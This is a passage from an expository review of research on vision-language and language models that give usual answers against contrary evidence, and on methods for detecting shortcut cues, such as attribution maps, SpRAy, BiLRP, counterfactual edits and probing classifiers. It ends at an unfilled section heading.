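Each altered picture in CounterCount comes with an outline of the parts the model has to count, so researchers can change the rest of the picture, or the model's use of it, without changing the evidence for the correct count.

In one experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues kept the marked parts sharp and blurred everything else, so the legs could still be counted but the animal was harder to recognise. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8 points. If the errors came only from poor vision, blurring most of the picture should not have improved accuracy.

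*Vision Language Models are Biased* found a much larger effect from removing the backgrounds, with average accuracy rising from 17.05% to 38.14%. However, some of those edits also changed the subject, which could have made the counting easier in other ways. Blurring is the cleaner test, although a feather or a hoof often still reveals the subject.

A second experiment changed the model instead of the picture. When these models produce an answer, they combine information from different parts of the input, giving each part a weight called attention. Many separate units, called heads, do this in parallel. If z_k is a head's raw score for part k of the input, the attention to part j is

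$$a_j=\frac{m_j\,e^{z_j}}{\sum_k m_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

Normally every m equals 1. Alzahrani and colleagues set m to 2 or 3 for the marked region, and in some runs to 0 for the rest of the picture. If the marked region had 5% of a head's attention, setting its m to 3 and leaving the others at 1 would raise its share to about 14%. They changed m only in the 5 to 10% of heads whose attention was already weighted most clearly toward the region.

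They had reason to expect an improvement because, in the two models they examined, the marked region received 35% and 20% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. Raising attention to that region improved accuracy on altered pictures in all 14 models whose internals they could access, by 3.3 points on average. The change adds no visual information, so any real gain must come from evidence already in the network. But they reported the best of 12 settings for each model, which may account for some of the gain.

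All these gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. They show that recognising the subject contributes to the errors and that models don't use all the visual evidence, but they don't measure how much of the gap each factor explains.

### Models released in 2026

The scores from *Vision Language Models are Biased* are now mostly of historical interest. The paper later added two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, which averaged 30.72% and 17.71% over the seven tasks. GPT-5's progress was uneven, as it counted the chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but the animals' legs less than 5% of the time.

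CounterCount includes several models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse than the best open models.

These figures don't show how much models have improved since 2025, because CounterCount is a different test. Random guessing scores 25% on its multiple-choice questions, and many of its changes are easier to see than an extra leg. However, the models' average on altered pictures fell only slightly, from 49.5% to 46.8%, when they had to write the number themselves.

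Alzahrani and colleagues also ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off by default. Switching it on in four open models, two small and two large, raised their average on altered pictures by 3.8 points. They did not try it with Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which might benefit more. A warning that some images were digitally altered raised the average of all 16 models by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The same warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting.

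It's unclear whether larger models are more or less prone to these errors. In the 2025 study, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 53% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version gave it 68% of the time. In CounterCount, larger versions usually did better, except in the Gemma 3 family. A larger model may have learned the usual answer more strongly but also be better at identifying what a picture shows, and which effect is greater could depend on the pictures.

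CDH-Bench, another test from 2026, uses 300 pairs of normal and altered pictures and covers other anomalies besides counting. According to Alzahrani and colleagues, it has few counting pairs and some of its pictures are ambiguous, so it is less useful for telling whether a model relied on prior knowledge or misread the picture.

### Medical questions with a familiar wrong answer

In a written medical case, the contrary evidence is stated plainly, so poor visual perception can't explain why a model keeps the usual answer. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. They based the questions on the Einstellung effect, the human tendency to stick with a familiar method when the situation calls for a different one.

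In one question, a patient who takes a blood thinner is unusually sleepy. This combination normally suggests bleeding in the brain, and one of the answer options points to that conclusion. But the patient also has no brain. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence has zero probability if there is a brain bleed, so it should override any prior, however strong.

Other questions give a laboratory value close to the usual treatment threshold and a reason that threshold doesn't apply to this patient. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, and the test-taker must decide whether there is enough to act on. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

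Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. These models date from around the end of 2024, so their scores are also out of date. The gap between the physicians and each model was statistically significant, but only five physicians took the test, and they had two hours for it.

The five physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on both sets, 51% and 52%. Whatever made those 20 questions hard for physicians had little effect on the model, so its errors probably have a somewhat different source.

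Kim and colleagues also measured the models' consistency by asking each question 15 times and changing the patient's age by a few days. The best models' answers were more consistent than their accuracy justified. As with the animals, repeating the question would not have shown a user that the answer was wrong.

### Whether frequency is the reason

Kim and colleagues suggest that models choose the trap answers because those answers often follow similar descriptions in training text. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They did not count how often blood thinners and brain bleeds occur together in any model's training data, as Merullo and colleagues did for countries and cities, and they did not pair each question with a version in which the familiar answer was right. The models did much better on 254 ordinary clinical questions, but those questions differ from the trap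 questions in more ways than the familiarity of the answer.

Other weaknesses could produce some of the same errors. A model that tends to act instead of asking for more information would do badly on many of the questions even if all the diseases were equally common. Models also invented facts. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 chose to recheck the pressure and falsely claimed that special cuffs could measure it on the forehead. Habit may have played a part in the choice to recheck, since this is a common recommendation for a doubtful reading. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their questions measure the Einstellung effect.

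The picture tests also did not measure how often "dog" and "four legs" appear together in training, although they used well-known subjects and confirmed that models know the usual number. A model could give the usual answer because it has seen that answer often, or because it has learned a general rule that dogs have four legs and applies it to every picture of a dog. To test the effect of frequency, researchers would have to compare subjects that appear more and less often in training, using pictures that show the evidence equally clearly.

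Comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare diseases does not by itself show whether the model is making a mistake, because a perfect reasoner would also do worse on rare ones. In the earlier example of causes that account for 95% and 5% of cases, if the evidence never favoured the rarer cause by more than 10 to 1, a perfect reasoner would get every common case right and every rare one wrong. A low score on rare diseases indicates a mistake only if a perfect reasoner would score higher on the same evidence.

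Testing whether a model keeps the usual answer when the evidence contradicts it requires calculating the right answer for the same patients. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that makes this calculation explicitly. A language model talks to the patient and turns the replies into findings, such as "fever: yes, probably". A separate program stores how common each disease is and how likely each finding is under each disease, and updates the probability of each disease with Bayes' rule. It then picks the question expected to be most informative. The program gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a set probability, or no diagnosis if none does within the allowed number of questions.

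For one set of simulated patients, covering 49 possible diseases, the system's probabilities come from about a million training records. Kesmen and colleagues report that the system did better than leading language models working alone. The comparison favours their system because those records come from the same artificial population as the test patients.

In another comparison, more relevant to base-rate attributions, they had a language model, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1, write down all the probabilities itself, and then used the same model as the competing doctor. They report that their system still did better. If so, the model's knowledge of the diseases could support better diagnoses than the model made on its own.

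However, that doesn't show that the model gave too much weight to common diseases. The separate program also chose the questions and decided when to stop, so it may have done better because it collected better evidence. A test of how well each weighs evidence would need to have both diagnose from the same completed list of findings.

### An overstrong prior, underweighted evidence or missing evidence

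Some of these results help show which of the three faults produces the usual answer. The clearest sign of the prior's influence is that accuracy falls when the subject's name is added. When *Vision Language Models are Biased* printed a name such as "Adidas" above each otherwise unchanged picture, average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. The name gives no information about how many stripes the pictured logo has, but it prompts the model to recall the usual number.

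Alzahrani and colleagues did roughly the opposite, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question, and found almost no change. The two results are compatible if a model can usually recognise the subject from the picture alone and a printed name strengthens that recognition. The name's effect shows that the prior influences the answer, but not that the prior is too strong, because a name could just as easily change the answers of a model that had a correct prior but gave the picture too little weight.

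The rectangles are the clearest example of underweighted evidence. There was no usual number for the model to favour, yet it often failed to report a difference that the probe showed it had encoded. The gains from raising attention to the marked region also suggest that evidence was underweighted. But the rectangle result comes from one model whose language part has only half a billion weights, so it may not apply to much larger models.

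After o4-mini was warned that the usual number was wrong, it mostly gave other wrong numbers. This is consistent with the network not having encoded the evidence in the picture. If an overly strong prior had been the only problem, the warning should have let the model get the correct number from the picture. But the network could also have encoded the fifth leg without using it.

In the medical questions, overlooking the evidence is a less likely explanation. A model that suggests measuring blood pressure on the forehead has probably registered that a limb is missing. But Kim and colleagues did not repeat their questions without the contrary evidence, or with two equally common diseases, so we can't tell from their results whether the models had too strong a prior or gave the evidence too little weight.

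## How reliance on a frequent cause is detected

A wrong answer on an unusual case is a reason to suspect that a model relies on the frequent cause, but it isn't proof, since the case may be hard. To confirm this, a tester has to find out which parts of the input the answer depends on.

### Accuracy by combination of cue and label

The most direct test is to group the test cases by cue and label and measure accuracy in each group. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, a network that uses only the metal token is 98% accurate on average, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy in the group where it is least accurate, is zero.

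In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in X-rays from two sources. All 272 positive training X-rays and 168 of the negative ones came from a GitHub collection. The other 2,552 negative X-rays came from the NIH, so every NIH X-ray was negative. On new X-rays, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It made no errors on NIH X-rays but wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from GitHub.

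Such a problem can be easy or hard to notice, depending on the mix of test cases. GitHub supplied 25 of the 70 negative test films, which brought the overall false positive rate to 14%. With the same mix as the training set, the rate would have been about 2.5%, and few people would have looked further.

Minority groups are usually small, so their scores are uncertain. With 25 films, a measured error rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 59%. A network can also score low for reasons other than relying on the source. The GitHub films came from several places and vary more than the NIH films, so they might be harder even for a network that ignored the source.

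The main limitation is that the tester must already suspect the cue and know which cases contain it. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that someone who didn't know where the films came from could easily have missed the problem.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. A tester can inspect the map without naming a suspect beforehand. The simplest kind uses gradients. If f is the network's score for "pneumonia" and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

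$$g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. A single backward pass through the network, much like the one used in training, gives the gradients for all pixels at once. If the largest gradients are at the edge of the film, where the token is, the tester has a reason to look there.

But a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a token, not how much the token contributes to the output. If a token is already so bright that making it brighter has no effect, its gradient is zero, even though removing it might reverse the diagnosis.

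Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score instead. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, goes to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here z_jk, the contribution of unit j to unit k in the layer above, is unit j's activation multiplied by the weight between them. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received contributions of 6 from the token and 2 from the lungs, the token gets a relevance of 3 and the lungs get 1. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the score that the map is meant to explain. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become enormous, so practical versions of LRP modify the formula.

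Each map describes one decision about one picture. Nobody can study thousands of them one by one, and a handful may not include a case where the network used the cue.

### Sorting many maps at once

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method clusters the maps of many inputs to look for the distinct strategies a network uses.

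The tester computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, such as horses. Spectral clustering, from which the method takes its name, then groups similar maps. It treats the maps as a network in which similar maps have strong links, and divides the network where the links are weak. Finally, the tester looks at some pictures from each cluster to see what their maps have in common.

In a well-known case, a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The relevance maps for such photographs assign most of the relevance to the corner and little to the horse, so they form a separate cluster from maps that follow the animal's outline. Once the tester has noticed the tag, the cluster provides a rough list of the pictures that contain it. The tester can then measure accuracy with and without the tag, as in the direct test.

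SpRAy therefore doesn't require anyone to suspect the tag in advance, but someone still has to recognise that a tag has nothing to do with horses. A tester who didn't know that doctors insert the chest tubes mentioned earlier after the diagnosis might miss a network's reliance on them. The method should also work best for cues that stay in one place, since a tint over the whole picture produces no distinctive shape in the maps. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and very small minority groups.

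### Models trained without labels

Many current classifiers are built on a model trained on pictures without class labels. Such a model gives related pictures similar internal representations. It has no score for "pneumonia" or "horse" to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained the similarity between two pictures' representations.

They measured similarity by multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding up the results. A version of LRP called BiLRP divides this sum among pairs of parts, one from each picture:

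$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{kk'}\frac{z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{ii'}z_{ik}\,z_{i'k'}}\,R_{kk'}$$

A high value for a pair means the two parts together lead the model to treat the pictures as similar. The researchers inspected such pairs directly instead of using clustering as SpRAy does.

The COVID-19 classifier used representations from PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented two positive films as similar largely because both had writing on them. This helps explain the 40% false positive rate, because negative films from the same collection can have similar writing. The analysis didn't use information about which source each film came from.

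They then tested three general image models, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, on photographs of trucks and fish. CLIP, which also learned from captions, matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner of both pictures, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins used the truck itself. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish, and CLIP responded especially to faces.

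A few pairs of pictures can't show how much this matters, so the researchers also measured accuracy after making the cues uninformative. For trucks, they put the logo on every picture. For fish, they kept only the pictures with people and balanced the classes.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
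| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The last row roughly shows how much harder the changed pictures were in general. On trucks, CLIP lost 4.5 points and the model trained with labels lost 0.6, which fits the finding that only CLIP relied on the logo. On fish, BarlowTwins lost 7.5 points, but CLIP lost only 2.7, barely more than the 2.0 that the model trained with labels lost. CLIP's attention to faces therefore seems to have done little harm, which the maps alone could not have shown.

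Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and any writing in the picture helps with that. So some irrelevant cues become influential because they were useful for an earlier training task and the classifier built on top inherited them, rather than because they often accompanied the right answer.

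Another case is a program that detects factory defects by comparing a picture with pictures of products without defects. Maps of what contributed to its score showed that part of the score came from very fine detail all over the picture, not from the defect. Switching to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%.

### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

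Kauffmann and colleagues were looking for Clever Hans strategies and knew what one might look like. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user with no particular cue in mind could use explanations to notice that a model relies on one. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

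The researchers planted the cues themselves, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that they would know the right answer in advance. The task with the hand X-rays was to estimate the stage of bone development, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a child before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

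They then checked whether each network had learned the cue. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the network did not already assign to the cue's class, then counted how many switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

They tested four kinds of attribution map: plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture; integrated gradients, which add up the gradients between a blank picture and the real one; and guided backpropagation, which passes back only the positive signals. The ideal map for a spurious network would highlight only the tag. The table shows how similar the maps were in three comparisons on the hand X-rays.

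| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged films, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged films, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious with normal network, both on untagged films | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

By one rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. Two unrelated pictures score almost zero.

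The attribution maps highlight a visible tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it to a fair extent when the network ignores it (second row). A highlighted feature therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it. For the blurred background, no method was reliable, even when the tester knew what to look for.

The third row represents a user who has only ordinary films without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if the two networks' maps are alike on such films, nothing will alert the user, and they conclude that the maps fail this test. But only guided backpropagation gave clearly similar maps. The other three methods' maps were only weakly similar, so these numbers are weak support for the conclusion. It may well be right anyway, because a real user has no normal network for comparison and a map of an untagged film has no tag to highlight.

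They also tested two other kinds of explanation. In the first, called TCAV, a user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures with stripes, and a program measures how strongly the network's output responds to that concept. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps, but only if the user thought to test for them. The second ranks the training examples by their influence on a decision. It also required the user to know the cue and choose a picture that contained it.

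In the last part of the study, 200 people rated how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before, and some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious network.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
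| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the spurious network, and only when they had been warned. Even without a warning, though, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the spurious network a lower median rating than the normal one, 3 compared with 4. A one-point drop to the middle of the scale would probably not stop a hospital from using a flawed network.

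*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) counts this result among the objections that a defence of post-hoc explanations must answer, and describes a "profound degree of pessimism" about them in medicine and elsewhere. It argues about the value of these explanations without offering a new test of whether they expose unknown cues. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents a method called BEE, which analyses a model's weights instead of its response to particular pictures. Its developers report that it can find and name spurious correlations without any examples in which the cue and the label do not match. If this holds up, it would help with the case that Adebayo and colleagues found hardest.

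Their results are compatible with those of Kauffmann and colleagues, who found writing and logos in pictures that contained them. Maps work best on visible cues of that kind. In both studies, the most convincing evidence of reliance came from changing the cue and recording the network's response.

### Changing one possible cause

A counterfactual probe changes one possible cause in an input and leaves everything else alone. The result is the difference between the two outputs:

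$$\Delta(x)=f(x_{\text{with cue}})-f(x_{\text{without cue}})$$

Suppose a chest X-ray shows clear lungs and a metal token, and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 80%. The tester digitally removes the token, and the probability drops by 65 percentage points to 15%.

Converting the result to odds makes it easier to compare with real evidence. The odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1 with the token and about 0.18 to 1 without it, so the token multiplies the odds by about 23. It has the same effect on the network's output as a finding with a likelihood ratio of about 23, whereas the correct ratio for a cue that carries no evidence about the diagnosis is 1.

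The tester can then vary the lungs while leaving out the token. If infected lungs raise the probability from 15% to 30%, they multiply the odds by only about 2.4. The network uses the lungs to some extent, but the token affects its output far more.

One film might be unusual, so testers repeat the change on many inputs and average the differences or count how many answers switch. Adebayo and colleagues used such a count to sort their networks. The test with altered animal pictures does the reverse, changing the evidence and leaving the familiar subject in place.

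### Replacing names with symbols

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaces the meaningful names in causal questions with symbols such as X₁ and X₂. Most of its analysis uses CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes/no questions, each with the probabilities needed to answer it. One question gives the probability that an alarm rings as 66% among people who drink coffee and 42% among those who don't, and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The answer follows from the numbers, so a model that reasons from them should do equally well with symbols.

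The test covered 14 models with openly available weights, five small ones with 3.8 to 14 billion weights and nine with 70 billion to about a trillion. The small models answered 500 questions of each of three kinds. Association questions ask what tends to go with what, intervention questions ask what would happen if someone changed a cause, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if things had been different. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

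| Question | Original names | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

The nine large models averaged a gap of 6.7 points on the intervention questions, so size made little difference. Only one, a version of Llama with 405 billion weights and unusual fine-tuning, did slightly better with symbols.

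The gap varied a lot by topic. In the small models, it was 21.3 points for questions about vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking. For questions about water, accuracy was 8.8 points higher with symbols. Yu and Zhou conclude that models answer from what they have learned about familiar causes where they have strong prior beliefs, and lose less accuracy where they don't.

Base-rate attributions would be expected to produce this pattern, but the evidence is incomplete. Candles and penguins were also among the five topics with the largest gaps, and it isn't obvious that models have strong beliefs about what candles or penguins cause. Yu and Zhou did not measure the strength of prior beliefs separately from the gap. Results for the same topic also differed widely between models.

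As a check, Yu and Zhou repeated the test on CLadder questions that already use invented words. The average gap was almost exactly zero. They take this to show that replacing names does no harm when the names carry no meaning. However, the models scored close to chance on these questions from the start, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and two of the five gave the same answer nearly every time. The same problem affects the association questions, which also showed no gap. Yu and Zhou cite that result as evidence that symbols don't simply make questions harder.

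The figures also come from models that had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, had a gap of 3.2 points on the intervention questions, although it failed to give a usable answer about a fifth of the time. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the small models, scored 72.2% on questions with symbols after seeing five solved examples, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without examples. At least some of the models can evidently work with the numbers when they reason first or see solved examples.

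### Edits that change too much or too little

A counterfactual probe is reliable only if its edit changes only the suspected cause, because any other change may account for the difference in output.

In the question about coffee and the alarm, the software replaced "drinking" with X₂ but missed "drink". The edited version still gives the probabilities for people who "drink coffee" but then asks whether "X₂ coffee" makes the alarm more likely, so a reader has to guess that the two are the same. A more serious error affects a question that originally asked whether a drug increases the chance of freckles. In the edited version, freckles are X₃ in the list of probabilities, but the final question asks about X₂, which stands for something else. The official answer no longer follows from the text, so a model marked wrong on this question may be reasoning correctly.

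Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some edits are ungrammatical, but argue that grammar can't explain the gap because it varies so much between topics. Yet the rate of faulty edits would probably vary between topics too, because each story has its own variable names and some are harder to replace than others. The two faulty examples are among three that the researchers picked because the model's confidence fell the most, so they don't show how common the fault is.

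The same test gave much larger gaps on two other sets of questions, about 27 to 30 points on CRASS and 11 to 18 on e-CARE. These sets ask about everyday situations and supply no probabilities, so replacing every noun removed some of the information needed to answer. People would presumably do worse without it too, so these gaps don't measure reliance on a shortcut. The smaller gap on CLadder is better evidence of that reliance.

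Changes to pictures can have similar side effects. Painting out a token leaves a smooth patch that the network may never have seen in training. A tester can check for this by making an equally large change that should not matter, such as painting out empty background, and subtracting its effect. For text, the tester could replace each name with another meaningful name from a different topic. If accuracy falls as much as it does with symbols, the editing itself probably caused the drop.

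An edit can also change too little. Removing the token from an NIH film might hardly affect the output, because other parts of the film also indicate which hospital it came from. A small difference therefore shows that the network doesn't depend on the token, but the network may still rely on other signs of the hospital.

### When activations and answers disagree

When changing the input doesn't change a model's output, a counterfactual probe can't show whether the model failed to represent the change or represented it without using it. To tell these cases apart, testers need a probing classifier trained on the model's activations.

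Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, trained such a classifier on CLadder questions that agree with common sense. They then used it unchanged on 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as one set in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the classifier recovered the direction that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes/no answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time. Larger models were no better at stating the right answer.

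Several controls rule out simple explanations. The right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. The classifier was at least 91.9% accurate at layers the researchers had fixed in advance, but averaged only 64 to 69% when they trained it on arbitrary labels. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that hadn't been trained to follow instructions had the same gap, so that training isn't the cause.

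A more serious problem is that the classifier's training questions came in pairs, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. The classifier could have learned to recognise the order in which a question names A and B, without using the evidence about them. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format. When they trained the classifier on one phrasing and tested it on others, it averaged 67.2% accuracy and in some cases did no better than chance.

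They therefore wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from shared causes and mere correlations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the classifier and the model's own answers were both right every time on these questions. This result supports the claim that the activations contain causal information, but it doesn't show the gap between activations and answers that gives the paper its title.

Changing the answer format gives better evidence for the gap. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when it had to say "yes" or "no" to whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to A. The correct arrow was always listed first, so a preference for the first option could have helped. But such a preference can't explain the whole difference, because the model scored below 40% when the options were "yes" followed by "no" and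 "yes" was always correct.

Some of the answers marked wrong may also be reasonable, because a question about whether smoking causes cancer doesn't always make clear whether it refers to the fictional world or the real one. Qwen2.5-72B was right 68.8% of the time with the plain wording and 23.7% of the time when the question asked about a "real" cause, which a reader could easily take to mean a cause in the world outside the story.

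Ding and Zhang also tried to show that the models use the information. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced its last-layer activations with those from a question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. But a model produces its next word from these activations, so replacing them all effectively copies the other question's answer, and the 24 corrections mostly reflect how often the two questions had the same right answer. Changing the activations only along the single direction in which the paired questions differ most had no detectable effect on accuracy.

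Neither kind of probe repairs the model it tests. Ding and Zhang did not change the models' weights, and removing a token from an X-ray changes only the image. The edited X-rays can later serve as training examples, but until someone retrains the network, it will still give clear lungs an 80% chance of pneumonia whenever a token appears beside them.

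## Telling a model the correct cause in its prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what caused the effect. A doctor could add to the prompt that a test has confirmed flu, then see whether the model stops attributing the patient's cough to a cold. To judge the result, the doctor needs to know how far the probability it gives to a cold should fall, which is usually not all the way to zero.

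### How far belief in the usual cause should fall

Suppose causes A and B occur independently, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. Each produces the effect with probability 0.8, and nothing else produces it. If both are present, the effect is absent only when both fail, so it occurs with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

Seeing the effect raises the probability of A from 0.6 to about 0.94. If someone then confirms B, Bayes' rule gives

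$$P(A\mid E,B)=\frac{0.6\times0.96}{0.6\times0.96+0.4\times0.8}\approx0.64$$

This drop from 0.94 to 0.64 is explaining away. B is enough to account for the effect, so the effect is now only weak evidence for A. The effect is still a little more likely with both causes (0.96) than with B alone (0.8), so the probability of A stays just above its prior.

Confirming B should reduce belief in A to zero only if A and B can't both be true. A dog in a picture can't have exactly four legs and exactly five, so confirming five rules out four. But a patient can have a cold and flu at once, so a model that ruled out a cold once flu was confirmed would miss some patients who have both.

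The size of the drop also depends on how well B explains the effect. If B produced the effect only 10% of the time, confirming it would lower the probability of A only from 0.99 to 0.92. The user could also be wrong. A reasoner who is 90% sure of B after hearing the user's statement should assign A a probability of 0.68, because A must be present in the 10% of cases where B is absent. A model that keeps some belief in the usual cause after a correction may therefore be reasoning well.

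### Whether language models explain away

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro problems with two independent causes and one effect, and compared their answers with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment. One prompt described a world in which high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Given some observations, the model then rated how likely one of the causes was on a scale from 0 to 100.

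When the effect was present, GPT-4o lowered its estimate of how likely one cause was the most after being told that the other was present, followed by Claude and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro raised their estimates instead, as if the causes tended to occur together. They made the same mistake when told nothing about the effect, as did the students to a lesser extent.

Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, extended the test to more than 20 models, some of them in several settings. She measured explaining away as

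$$P(A\mid E,\text{not }B)-P(A\mid E,B)$$

In the example above, this difference is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, because ruling out B makes A certain. The difference was 0.09 for the students. It was positive in 27 of 30 model settings and larger than the students' in 24.

The difference can be too large. Confirming B should never push A below its prior, so the difference should not exceed one minus that prior. If the prior is 0.5, a model with a difference of 0.7 discounts A too much. The prompts gave no probabilities, so there was no single right answer to compare the models with.

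A small difference isn't necessarily a mistake either. If the effect in the example also occurred 30% of the time with neither cause present, the correct difference would be only 0.18. The students may have assumed other causes, which the prompts neither mentioned nor ruled out. Their answer slider also started at 50, which could have kept their answers closer together. But neither the assumption nor the slider explains why they treated independent causes as related.

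Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, then replaced the names of the causes and the effect in some prompts with random strings, so that knowledge of the topic could not help or mislead. To other prompts they added irrelevant text, such as a sentence about interest rates. Most models still explained away more strongly than the students had with the original prompts, but the irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers under every condition. No students saw the altered prompts, so it's unclear whether people would have handled them better.

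These results show that most of the models can apply the logic of explaining away, but neither cause in these problems was the usual explanation for the effect. The psychologists had chosen topics that students knew little about and had reversed the direction of some causes, so some readers were told that high urbanization produced low mobility and others that it produced high mobility. A model might do well on such problems and still keep giving a cause that it has seen thousands of times in training, even when the prompt gives a different one.

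### What step-by-step reasoning changes

In Dettki's study, some models that had not shown explaining away, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did show it when asked to reason before answering. Reasoning slightly weakened the effect in others that already showed it strongly, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. In the 2026 study, irrelevant text reduced explaining away, and reasoning largely restored it.

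Reasoning seems to help less when the right answer is surprising. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real policies. One case came from an experiment in which day-care centres began fining parents who arrived late, and more parents then arrived late. Models got this case right 39% of the time.

Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17 in the study's baseline cases but by only about 5 in counter-intuitive ones. A model that starts with a 20% chance of being right would reach 81% in the baseline cases and 55% in the counter-intuitive ones. The paper suggests that the first step of the reasoning follows the intuitive answer and later steps only partly correct it.

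The result is a reason to doubt that reasoning alone will overcome a strong expectation. But the models in these cases weren't told the correct cause, so the result doesn't measure how much reasoning helps a model that has the cause in its prompt.

### Stated probabilities and example flips

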